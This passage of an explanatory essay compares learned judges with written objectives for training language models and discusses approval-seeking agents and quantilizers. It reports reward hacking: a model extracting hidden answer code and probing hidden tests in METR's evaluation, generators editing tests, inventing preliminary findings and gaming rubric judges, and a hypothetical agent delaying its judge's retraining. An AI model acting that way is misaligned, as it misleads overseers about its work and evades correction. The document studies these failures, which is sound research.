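Retraining works best on errors that arise because the generator has moved away from the judge's training data, as with the overused phrase in the worked example. It corrects an error only if the generator produces that error often enough. If a harmful kind of output occurs once in 10,000 summaries, most batches of 1,000 won't contain it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) points out that sampling the generator's own outputs fails when a judge is wrong about a rare set of outputs. It proposes having experts label a small number of outputs, chosen to limit the damage the judge's errors could do in later training. Unlike the labels in co-training, these record whether an output is good. In tests on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the judge with labels on the chosen outputs reduced exploitation, but using labels on the untrained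 generator's ordinary outputs did not.

More negatives can't correct a bad choice of references. If the references are summaries by an editor who often gives the wrong month, a more accurate judge would only make the generator copy her mistakes more exactly.

Retraining also can't help with differences that the judge is unable to detect. If a judge scores everything at 0.5, that may mean the generator's output matches the references, or that the judge can't detect the differences that remain. When Bou and colleagues used the smallest judge for multiplication, the generator still got about 14% of the answers wrong at its best. They knew the error rate only because they had a verifier to check the answers.

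### Grant proposals with invented findings

In their most ambitious test, Bou and colleagues trained a generator to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only a title. The generator had 32 billion parameters and the judge had 235 billion. The references were nearly 20,000 abstracts of real grants. Evaluators saw a real and a generated abstract for the same title and had to identify the generated one. The fooling rate is the share of comparisons they got wrong, so guessing would give 50%.

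| Generator | Human experts fooled | Model judges fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44% | at most 4% |
| After training with the co-trained judge | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

The human evaluators had doctorates in biomedical fields or were studying for them. They did no better than chance at telling the trained generator's abstracts from real ones. But the untrained generator had already fooled them 44% of the time, and the 55% figure after training has a margin of error of nine points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The five model judges' results are stronger evidence of a change, but these judges still picked out the generated abstract about two-thirds of the time after training. Some difference from the real abstracts therefore remained, though the human experts couldn't reliably detect it.

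Bou and colleagues noticed that the abstracts became more coherent as training went on. Later ones presented preliminary findings, although the generator had none, then drew hypotheses from them and proposed experiments to test those hypotheses. One abstract claims that a treatment for acute kidney injury worked better in preliminary mouse studies than the most advanced drug in development. Another claims that a new screening method identified a gene as essential to young blood stem cells. Both fooled all five model judges and most of the human experts.

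The generator had done what the reward encouraged. Its instructions asked for a plausible abstract, and the judge rewarded likeness to real ones, which often report preliminary findings. An honest abstract would have had to admit there were no results yet, and a retrained judge could soon have learned to treat such admissions as a sign of generated text. The judge saw only the title and abstract, so it couldn't check whether anyone had done the experiments. A larger judge might catch scientifically implausible claims, but a plausible false claim can read exactly like a true one.

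Bou and colleagues acknowledge that the generator worked from titles alone. They suggest next giving the generator and the judge the same real research results, so that the judge could learn to penalise abstracts that contradict them.

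## Learned judges compared with written objectives

Instead of repairing a learned judge, a developer can replace it with a written objective, such as a set of tests or a points formula. A written objective has no training data, so it can't pick up the wrong standard from a coincidence in the examples. But it leaves out whatever its author didn't think to state, and a generator can exploit the omission.

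### A boat race and a software exam

The best-known case of a faulty written objective comes from OpenAI's blog post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), about the boat-racing game Coast Runners. According to DeepMind (2020), the designers wanted the boat to finish the race as quickly as possible, but they rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to circle, hitting the same blocks over and over.

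Once people know about the circling, they can find the fault by reading the reward and can repair it mathematically. DeepMind notes that extra rewards can change the best behaviour unless they are "potential-based", meaning they have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which Fu and colleagues had to allow for in their learned rewards. If Φ is the boat's distance along the course and γ is 1, the boat gains points for moving forward and loses the same number for going back. A developer can therefore prove before training starts that a full circle earns nothing.

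Tests for more capable systems have gaps too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses over 100 tasks, the longest of which take people a day. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated at a higher rate than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another it submitted code that revealed information about the hidden tests. The estimated task length depended mostly on how METR scored such attempts.

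| How METR scores detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement, and it thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The tests alone would have produced the last figure, because they counted cheating as success. METR had to decide which successes were legitimate to get the first, using a definition of cheating that refers to the "expected evaluation constraints". So scoring the model required someone's judgement even with automatic tests. METR was only measuring the model, but in training, every undetected cheat would have earned a reward.

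### Combining tests with examples

Passing the tests is also only part of what a programmer wants from a repair. In *Right in the Right Way*, published in July 2026, Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT therefore combine a verifier with a discriminator. Their method, VARL, gives each output the reward

R = v × D,

where v is 1 if the output passes the verifier and 0 if it fails, and D is the discriminator's score. The discriminator trains alongside the generator. They compared this product with each score alone on three tasks.

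| Task | Verifier only | Discriminator only | Both, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | High accuracy, but large rewrites | Small edits, but no gain in accuracy | Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, with small edits |
| Writing stories | Highest win rate, but a narrow range of styles | Human-like range, but little gain in win rate | Win rate rose from 2% to 22%, with a range closer to people's |
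| Arithmetic puzzle with a flawed test | Exploited the test | Little exploitation, but little gain in accuracy | True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, with about 1% exploitation |

The bug-fixing data came from programming competitions. Each of the 22,000 training examples had a faulty program, a set of tests and a person's repair. The generator trained on tests alone usually rewrote the whole program, despite instructions not to. The generator trained with the discriminator as well made edits whose sizes closely matched those of human repairs. Edit size is easy to compute, so a developer could have written a penalty for it instead. A discriminator's advantage would be in qualities that nobody thought to measure, which this comparison doesn't test.

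For the stories, v was itself the verdict of a learned judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which compared each story with one that a person had written for the same prompt. GPT-5.5 made the final comparisons that gave the win rates. A rate of 50% would mean that GPT-5.5 chose the generator's stories as often as the human ones, so 22% is a big improvement but still well below that level. Training on Gemini's verdict alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of those stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods.

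The puzzle was Countdown-Code, which Bou and colleagues also used. The generator submits one file with its arithmetic expression and another with the test that checks it. The software runs the submitted test, a flaw that lets the generator edit the test to accept anything. Damani and colleagues measured true accuracy with the original test. VARL's accuracy came close to that of a generator trained on the original test throughout.

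Damani and colleagues tested a simpler method, in which they fine-tuned the generator on the references, then trained it against the verifier with a KL penalty. They tried three settings, including no penalty, and the generator exploited the test in over 96% of outputs each time. Even the strongest penalty, a β of 0.01, may have been too small to prevent this. Suppose the fine-tuned generator edits the test once in 100 outputs. If training makes it do so every time, the KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6. The penalty is then only 0.046 points, while passing the test earns a full point.

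With the discriminator, by contrast, exploitation rose at around step 30 and soon fell back, probably because the discriminator had learned that edited tests were a sign of generated output. About 10% of the references also contained edited tests, so the formula for the ideal discriminator implies that a generator that matched the references would exploit the test 10% of the time. The trained generator ended up at about 1%, possibly because Damani and colleagues used a replay buffer, which would have kept the discriminator's scores for earlier exploits low. They don't claim that VARL always prevents exploitation. If most of the references had contained edited tests, the discriminator would have rewarded the generator for editing tests too.

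### Why multiplying beats adding

A developer could also add the two scores. Suppose the discriminator has learned to give 0.02 to an edited test and 0.5 to an honest attempt, correct or not.

| Output | v | D | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Edited test | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

If the generator solves the puzzle with probability s, an honest attempt earns s + 0.5 on average under the sum. Editing the test earns 1.02, which is more unless s is above 52%. Under the product, an honest attempt earns 0.5s, which beats the 0.02 for editing the test when s is above 4%. For a generator that starts at 20% accuracy, cheating therefore earns more than an honest attempt under the sum but less under the product. In the experiments, adding did much worse than multiplying on this puzzle. On bug fixing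 the choice made little difference, perhaps because the discriminator gave higher scores to smaller edits either way.

When every honest attempt at a puzzle fails, the product is still slightly higher for an answer that edits the test. The usual form of GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so one such exploit among eight answers would get an advantage of about 2.5, even if its reward was only 0.02. Damani and colleagues left out this division, which keeps the advantage below 0.02.

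Multiplying the verifier's result by the discriminator's score, D, also limits which form of that score will work. The average reward equals the share of outputs that pass the verifier times the average D among those that pass. If a developer replaced D with log[D/(1 − D)], the ideal score would be log(p/q), where p and q are an output's probabilities under the example data and the generator. The average of that score over the generator's outputs is minus a KL divergence, which is never above zero, so passing more tests would lower the reward. D itself is always between 0 and 1, so passing a test never lowers the reward.

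### What the discriminator sees

Damani and colleagues gave their story discriminator descriptions of the stories instead of the stories themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote each description under five headings (plot and structure, characterisation, coherence, style, and engagement and originality), with at most three sentences per heading.

When the discriminator received the full text of the stories instead of descriptions, it relied heavily on length. The generator's stories then swung between long and short as the two models adapted to each other, and the reward from Gemini's comparisons was lower than with descriptions. The descriptions hid most of the information about length, so the discriminator had to use other differences.

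This remedy puts part of the standard into writing. Someone chose the five headings, and a quality that the descriptions leave out, such as sentence rhythm, can't affect the discriminator's score. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the descriptions and compared the stories during training, so anything it overlooked could have had no effect on either part of the reward.

### Can a discriminator replace the verifier?

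In these experiments, the discriminator alone barely improved accuracy, but Bou and colleagues found that a discriminator alone could match a verifier. Both groups used Countdown-Code, so their set-ups are easy to compare.

| | Damani and colleagues | Bou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | 3 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
| Discriminator | Same size as the generator | 1.7 to 32 billion parameters |
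| Training | One pass through 15,000 puzzles | Up to about 43 passes through 15,000 puzzles |
| References | About 10% had an edited test | A program had removed all faulty ones |
| What the discriminator read | Both submitted files | The rules, the expression, and whether the test had changed |

Training length probably explains much of the difference. In the experiment by Bou and colleagues, the largest judge needed about 17 passes through the puzzles to overtake the verifier, while Damani and colleagues stopped after one pass. The judge's size also matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Bou and colleagues still got much better results with a judge no bigger than the generator than with fine-tuning on the same references.

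They also made the judge's task easier by stating in its input whether the generator had changed the test. They saw little exploitation of the test, but their generator, unlike the other group's, had never trained on examples of cheating.

Judging bug fixes is harder for a discriminator than judging either group's arithmetic. It only has to do a sum to reject a wrong expression, but to reject a wrong repair it may have to work out what a program does with inputs it hasn't been shown. It can more easily recognise human work by the size of the edit, so a generator can learn to make small edits without fixing anything. Damani and colleagues point out that if correctness had been easy to learn from the references, the discriminator would in effect have become a verifier.

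A discriminator can probably replace a verifier when it can check the work itself, the references are reliable, and training lasts long enough to remove the differences between the model's outputs and the references that are easier to spot. Neither group varied all of these conditions separately. Training a much larger discriminator on the bug-fixing task for many more passes would be a useful test.

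### Rubrics and constitutions

A rubric states its criteria in writing, but a learned model decides whether an output meets them. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this kind of grading to train a language model on about 20,000 medical questions, and did the same in science. Another language model wrote a separate rubric for each question, guided by a reference answer. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over four hours. Its rubric requires a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents and gives further credit for explaining why the doctor should correct only part of the imbalance at first.

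One way to score an answer is to divide the total weight of the criteria it meets by the total weight of all the criteria. Suppose a rubric for the bridge story has two essential criteria weighted 1.0 each (the summary says that the council will close the bridge, and that the closure will last six months), an important one weighted 0.7 (it says that engineers found cracks), and a pitfall weighted 0.9 (it invents nothing). A summary that omits only the cracks scores 2.9/3.6, or 0.81. A summary that meets all four criteria scores 1.0, even if it repeats itself three times.

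The best results in the main tests came from a looser method, in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer one overall score. On 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, models scored 23.9% when trained without a rubric, 31.7% when trained with a judge that saw a reference answer, and 35.9% when trained with rubrics based on reference answers. Rubrics written by people did about as well, at 34.8%. In a separate test, one generic rubric for every question did worse than rubrics written for each question.

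The HealthBench gains may be partly misleading because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, so the generator could have learned to write answers that suited that model. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with fixed answers, the relative gain over training without rubrics was at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

Removing the pitfalls from the rubrics made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that useful pitfalls are hard to write because the writer has to anticipate how the model will go wrong. The designers of the boat's reward had the same difficulty.

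Later experiments found that one way to exploit a rubric is to meet its criteria while getting worse in ways it doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues used strong judges to compare a rubric-trained model with the same model before that training. The trained model won when the judges used the rubrics, but judges of the same class preferred the original model's answers when they compared them without the rubrics. The rubrics mostly gave credit for including things, so the model could gain points while its answers became less precise, relevant and concise.

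The second way is to persuade the judge that an answer meets a criterion when it doesn't. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists biases that a judge brings to a rubric, including a preference for answers that certify their own quality. *OPD Before RL* (2026) measured the effect by regrading answers that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric, this time instructing the judge not to reward such claims alone. The mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

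A better rubric helps with the first problem, and a better judge helps with the second. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in rubrics before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the generator trains on a slightly different rubric each time.

A written constitution states general principles that apply to every prompt. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a language model picks whichever of two outputs better fits a principle, and those choices are used to train a preference model. Anyone can read the principles, but what counts as "harmful" or "honest" in a particular case depends on the models that apply them. A written principle affects training only through the data and scores that developers derive from it. OpenAI's Model Spec included guidance against sycophancy, but this didn't prevent the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

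### A learned model that chooses the test

With a rubric, a learned model checks the output against a fixed list of criteria. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a learned critic that reads the output and names one criterion the output probably fails, such as the accuracy of a date in a biography or the handling of an unusual input to a program. An external check then decides whether the output fails that criterion. If it does, the critic gets 1 point and the generator gets none; otherwise, the generator gets the point.

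The method works because an output that meets the criterion it is most likely to fail also meets all the others. If a critic could always find that criterion, checking it alone would be as informative as checking them all. Real critics miss some faults, so training improves the critic along with the generator.

One test of the critic method used eight-sentence biographies, with facts checked against Wikipedia. An 8-billion-parameter model started with 65.3% of its facts correct. Training against a fixed learned judge raised this to 72.3%. Training with every fact checked raised it to 86.7% and took about 439,000 checks, while the critic method reached 88.9% with about 77,000. On four-sentence biographies, training against the fixed judge lowered the share of correct facts from 69.6% to 65.4%.

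The result favours written checks over a fixed judge for factual accuracy, but the judge was a general preference model, a weak baseline because nobody trained it to check biographies. The method also needs an external check for whatever the critic names, and no program could verify a complaint that a story is dull.

### The overall comparison

All of these systems combine written choices with learned or human judgement. Even the judge-only runs by Bou and colleagues relied on written rules, and METR had to interpret what counted as passing its written tests. Written objectives and learned judges therefore differ only in degree, but the difference still affects what developers and others can do with the standard.

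| | Mostly written objective | Mostly learned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whatever its author stated | Unstated qualities too, if the examples or choices reflect them |
| Reading and contesting it | People can read the standard and object to a particular rule | People can object to the data, labels or instructions, but must infer the standard from scores |
| Finding errors | Read the rules and inspect high-scoring outputs | Score many varied outputs and inspect the highest |
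| Repairing errors | Change a rule, then check for new gaps | Change the data or labels and retrain, then check old behaviour again |
| Cost | Experts' time to write it; tests are usually cheap to run | Examples or choices, plus training and running a second model |
| Typical failure | The output meets the stated rule but misses its purpose | The output has a feature that the judge mistakes for quality |

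A written objective is more useful for diagnosing failures than for predicting them. The boat's designers could read their reward and still didn't foresee the circling. After a failure, though, people can identify the rule responsible and argue about what should replace it. If a discriminator gives a writer's story 0.31, she has no rule to dispute. She can ask which stories served as references, but the answer may not explain her score.

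Fixing a written objective can also be more certain to work than using a learned judge. In Countdown-Code, a developer who knows about the flaw can run the original test, and then no edit to the submitted copy will earn any reward. VARL reached nearly the same result without anyone writing that rule. It would be most useful against flaws the developer doesn't know about, but the experiment could only imitate these by leaving a known flaw in place.

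Whether a learned judge or a written objective takes more resources depends on the task. Multiplying two numbers to check an answer takes almost no compute, while the largest judge for Countdown-Code had about 19 times as many parameters as the generator it trained. For biographies, however, checking every fact took more resources than using a learned judge. Rubrics require someone to write the criteria and a model to apply them to every output.

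A written objective is the better choice when a program can check nearly everything that matters, as with arithmetic or chemical formulae. It also suits requirements that must hold in every case, such as a rule that an agent may not alter its own tests, and it suits decisions that the people affected must be able to challenge. When good examples are easy to collect but nobody can list what they have in common, as with the tone of a story, a learned judge is better. Developers who use one should limit how much they optimise against it and have people read the highest-scoring outputs.

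Many tasks have both kinds of requirement. For example, a code repair has to pass its tests and be clear to a programmer. Multiplying the two scores suits this case, because a human-looking repair that fails the tests then scores zero. When only some questions have fixed answers, a developer can use a different reward for each kind of question. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a system that used verifiers for questions with fixed answers and rubrics for the rest, and did better than with either alone.

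## Approval as a training signal and approval as a goal

A developer who has chosen a judge, a verifier or a mixture of the two still has to decide how to use the score. The same judge can filter finished outputs, provide the reward for training a generator, or serve as the goal of an agent that plans its own actions, and a flaw that hardly matters in the first use can be disastrous in the last.

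### One judge, three uses

Take the judge that overrates any summary ending "The council confirmed this", and suppose the generator ends one summary in 1,000 that way.

When the judge is used as a filter, it picks the best of ten finished summaries. It can pick one containing the phrase only if the phrase appears among the ten, which happens about 1% of the time. The generator isn't updated based on the result, so the risk is the same for the next article.

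Using the judge's score as a reward changes what the generator writes. As in the earlier retraining example, once the generator has written the phrase by chance and received a high score, it writes the phrase more often. Training gives it only a habit of ending summaries in a certain way, and it can learn this habit without any information about the judge.

When the judge's approval is a goal, the agent chooses its actions to bring that approval about. Suppose the agent can run programs and send messages, and it picks the plan it expects the judge to rate highest. It can test thousands of closing phrases on a copy of the judge to find one that raises its rating, even if it was never rewarded for using that phrase. If developers plan to retrain the judge, the agent has a reason to look for another flaw or to delay the retraining. In his dispute with Hibbard, Yudkowsky imagined a machine with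 this kind of goal, which fills space with speakers chirping praise.

### Turner's case against approval as a goal

In a series of posts in 2022, the AI-safety researcher Alex Turner argued that developers should not build agents that pursue a judge's approval. One of them, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, criticises a two-step plan that Paul Christiano, the first author of the backflip paper, had described in an interview. Developers first find an objective that captures what people want (outer alignment), then build a system that has adopted that objective and pursues nothing else (inner alignment). Turner's argument against the plan runs as follows:

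1. An agent that wants high evaluations has reason to seek out the judge's errors, because an overrated plan serves its goal as well as a good one.
2. Developers can't build a judge that is free of such errors over every plan a capable agent might think of.
3. Developers should therefore build agents that care about the thing itself and not about evaluations of it.

Turner illustrates the first step with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. In one version, the boy comes to care about working hard and behaving well, while in the other he cares about choosing plans that his mother would rate as hard-working and well-behaved. At first the two boys act alike. As the second boy gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives slightly better ratings to plans that keep him near the teacher. Eventually he finds that she would rate a plan at 10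 million, instead of her usual 8 or 9, if it had him scribble certain symbols on a blackboard and tilt his head by 63 degrees.

The first step is close to true by definition, but it applies only to agents whose goal is a high evaluation. Turner doesn't object to every agent that evaluates its plans. A man who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluation, but his goal is to have fun. He would be in the second boy's position only if his aim in life were to find the plan he would rate most highly.

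The second step depends on the number of possible plans. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 100 moments has 10^100 plans to search, and one badly overrated plan is enough to mislead it. Turner is 95% confident that a judge of real-world plans will give high scores to some that have nothing to do with what it was meant to measure. He adds that simpler goals don't seem to help. Nobody has found an objective that a very capable agent could safely maximise for making diamonds, or even for putting a single strawberry on a plate. He allows a trivial exception, a judge that gives full marks to one exact plan and zero to all others, but a developer who could write that judge would already know what to do.

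The experiments with learned judges support the second step, since generators much weaker than Turner's imagined agent found errors in most of the judges. But the experiments can't show that every future judge will fail.

Turner argues that seeking high evaluations of diamonds is a different goal from making diamonds, not a slightly inaccurate version of it. He compares two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink stones and the other white. He expects that both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent. But an agent that wants high estimates of how many diamonds its plan will produce might make none.

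### The chisel and the statue

Turner's alternative to the third step depends on distinguishing what trains a system from what the system wants. He compares a reward to a chisel, which shapes the statue but doesn't have to look like it. Reinforcement learning uses the reward to adjust the generator's parameters, but the update rule doesn't require the generator to want the reward, or even to represent it.

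Dog training shows the difference between a training signal and a goal. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. She has no interest in lifted paws for their own sake, and a dog that lifted its paws all day would be useless to her. She gives the treat because lifting the paws is a step towards standing.

One objection is that training selects systems for high reward, so it should produce systems that seek reward. Turner answers that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward. If an agent is rewarded for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training favours agents that want reward, agents that want to reach the goal and agents that want red things. He also points out that evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people want many other things.

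If Turner is right, a judge can be good enough to train with and still be unsafe to maximise, because in training it only has to score the outputs the generator produces, while as a goal it has to score correctly every plan the agent could find. He thinks the early and middle parts of training matter most, because a superintelligent system could switch off its own updates, and the judge's scores would then have no effect.

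The demand on a training judge is weaker but still heavy, because outputs change during training and the judge has to stay accurate on ones that nobody had seen when training began. The refusals that misled Liu and colleagues' gold judge, for example, took hundreds of steps to develop.

Turner also argues that an agent with values of its own wouldn't fool itself. In his account, an agent that wants diamonds uses its idea of a diamond to choose plans. It doesn't want to find things that merely trigger the idea, because fooling itself would leave it with fewer diamonds. A reader suggested that the hard-working boy might learn that brain surgery could make him less distractible, ask a friend to operate, and die. Turner agreed that such an agent can make serious mistakes, and claims only that it isn't searching for them.

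### Shah and Dai object

Rohin Shah, another AI-safety researcher, argued in the comments that instilling values directly has the same problem in another form. Developers still have to give the agent the right value, and they might instill the wrong one, as with a boy who learns to value challenging work, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Or they might reward an agent for producing diamonds when it has only held a picture of diamonds in front of the camera, and the agent may then learn to want pictures. The judge's errors during training become errors in the agent's values, and a capable agent will pursue those values effectively.

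Shah also disputed the second step of the argument. In his view, an imperfect judge is enough if the agent it evaluates can't exploit it. The judge could examine all the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself. It could reject any plan to search for the judge's errors, and any plan that would make the agent much more capable without improving the judge to match.

His third point was that designers who use a judge don't have to settle the agent's values in advance. A developer who makes an agent value diamonds must choose diamonds beforehand. If the agent instead pursues a judge's approval, people who don't know whether diamonds or sapphires are better can give the highest rating to a plan that helps them find out.

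Wei Dai, who also commented on the posts, raised a different problem. Many people reason their way into cults and crazy ideologies even though they have values of their own, which is what Turner recommends for AI. An AI might have to do as much thinking as a whole society to be as capable as one, and it could come across dangerous ideas just as often.

Turner's main answer to Shah is that an agent with imperfect values can still act well, while a judge has to be perfect if an agent is maximising its approval. A student who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will probably both do well at school. He thinks an AI that strongly values both people and paperclips would protect people and make paperclips. Shah accepted that small differences in values might be harmless, but he was worried about agents that want something else entirely, such as pictures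 of diamonds instead of diamonds.

Turner also thinks relying on a stronger judge is a mistake, because one part of the system would then be trying to cheat while another tried to stop it. Shah replied that a developer who instils values is in much the same position, since people must keep correcting those values while the agent looks for whatever best satisfies them. Another commenter thought the two cases differ because an agent with slightly wrong values has no particular reason to move further from what people want, whereas an agent that wants approval gains from every error it finds in the judge.

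The same commenter used the backflip experiment to answer the point about settling values in advance. In that experiment, nobody had to define a backflip, and the trained robot doesn't consult the judge. The designers did have to decide that they wanted a backflip, but they would have had to do that anyway. The commenter conceded to Shah that an approval-seeking agent has one real advantage, which is that developers can change its behaviour after training by changing the judge.

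Turner conceded to Dai that people do sometimes fall for such ideas, and said he now believed dangerous thoughts were more common than he had previously believed. But he thought other people had often designed the ideas to be persuasive, and he expected intelligent agents to try to avoid them.

The exchange ended without agreement. Turner still thought that pursuing approval was the wrong design. Shah was unsure which design was better, but said he would pick approval if he had to choose, mainly because people don't know what they want an AI to want. They also couldn't agree on a definition. Turner had written a short program for a diamond-seeking agent, and Shah couldn't see how approval-seeking agents differed in kind from it.

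In practice they were closer than this suggests. Shah wanted developers to use the best judge they could during training. He thought it would be acceptable if the resulting agent happened to pursue approval, but he wasn't proposing that they set out to build one that did. Turner's own plan for a diamond-seeking agent also relies on rewarding the agent during training. So they mainly disagree about how bad it would be if training produced an agent that wanted the judge's approval. Turner gives good reasons not to aim for such an agent, but Shah is right that developers also need a reliable way to get a different one.

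### Do trained models pursue the reward?

In 2022, Turner saw no strong reason to expect reward to become a system's goal, though he did not rule it out. He limited his claim to algorithms that reinforce actions without first building a model of their consequences. The writer Gwern still thought him too confident, and *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. In a 2025 correction, Turner said he had not realised that a language model's earlier training on text would allow it to think about reward from the start of reinforcement learning, which could then strengthen those thoughts. He now says that RLHF may well do this and that only evidence can settle the question.

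*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, March 2026) provides some evidence. The paper uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside its assigned task. By the end of a phase of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, this reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that OpenAI's researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training. The reasoning could also be wrong. In a test where the right behaviour was to refuse dangerous instructions, a model might realise that it was in an alignment test but conclude that following every instruction would earn the reward.

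A model may write about a grader without acting on what it writes, or act on a belief about the grader that it never writes down. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues therefore measured behaviour in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They gave models opposing beliefs about what the grader preferred and checked how far the models' behaviour shifted to match. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), defines a reward-seeker as a model that targets the grader's judgments directly instead of the behaviour its designers intended.

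Apollo Research, which tests AI models and worked with OpenAI on the study, gives figures of 24% for an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) and 40% for a later one. To check the method, the researchers tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had been deliberately trained to be exploitative. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86%, compared with 33% for the ordinary version. Apollo concludes that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking.

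This counts against any confident claim that language models won't come to care what the grader wants. But a shift in behaviour doesn't show why the model cares. It might want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, or it might treat the grader's preferences as a clue to what its developers want. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model whose reasoning has so many layers of guesses about other people's intentions that nearly any interpretation fits.

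Researchers also disagree about how strange the behaviour is. In the discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one participant objects that any capable language model will consider what real-world process produced its input, so it is unsurprising that models think about tests. A reply cites the experiment with opposing beliefs as evidence that models adapt to what they think the grader wants.

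Such reasoning seems to be rare in ordinary use. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* quotes figures showing that reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. It suggests that these figures are probably too low, and that they would probably have been higher for an earlier model.

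Training a system with a reward does not always make the reward its goal. Højmark and colleagues recall a game-playing agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Turner could cite this as a case in which the reward did not become the agent's goal, though Shah could answer that the coin did not become its goal either.

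### Quantilizers

A developer who can't be sure what goal a system has learned can still limit how hard it optimises. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a precise way to do this, which she called a quantilizer. It starts from an ordinary way of producing outputs, such as sampling from a generator that has not been trained against the judge. Then it ranks the possible outputs by the judge's score, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from those in proportion to how likely the ordinary method was to produce them. With q = 0.1 it samples from the best tenth, whereas a maximiser would take the single highest-scoring output.

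The method comes with a guarantee. The outputs in the top fraction had a total probability of q before the selection and have a total of 1 afterwards, so each becomes 1/q times as likely. All the others drop to zero. No output can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If every output causes some amount of harm, zero or more, then

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary sampling.

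Nobody needs to know which outputs are harmful, and the guarantee holds however badly the judge scores them.

Suppose, as before, that one output in 1,000 has a flaw that the judge greatly overrates. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer chooses a flawed output at most 0.001/0.1 = 1% of the time. The table uses the earlier quality figures, an average of 0 for ordinary outputs and −5 for flawed ones.

| q | Chance of a flawed output | Average quality | Average quality without the flaw |
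|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary sampling) | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −5.0 | 2.4 |

At q = 0.001, the top fraction contains only flawed outputs. At q = 0.1, the flaw does little damage, but if the judge is sound, the quantilizer reaches an average quality of only 1.2, while the best of 1,000 outputs would average 2.3. The limit also applies to good outputs, so at q = 0.1 a brilliant idea that occurs once in a million samples can become at most ten times as common.

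A quantilizer gives a stronger guarantee than a limit on KL divergence. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, outputs that occurred once in a billion could rise to 1% of all outputs within a small KL limit. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would produce them at most once in 100 million.

A quantilizer's safety depends on ordinary sampling being safe. If ordinary sampling causes a catastrophe once in a million choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may cause one as often as once in 100,000, so a system that makes 100,000 choices could cause up to one catastrophe on average. If 20% of ordinary outputs already exploit the judge, the bound for q = 0.1 is 200%, which is too high to rule anything out. The danger is greatest when the ordinary outputs come from a model that has become a reward-seeker.

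Turner asks where the ordinary distribution would come from and how anyone would choose q. He doubts that any value of q would yield mostly plans that produce real diamonds if every possible plan were equally likely. For summaries, a language model trained on human writing is a more promising starting point, because people already know roughly what its ordinary summaries are like and how much harm they do. An agent that has to do things nobody has done before may have no ordinary behaviour that is both known to be safe and good enough to select from.
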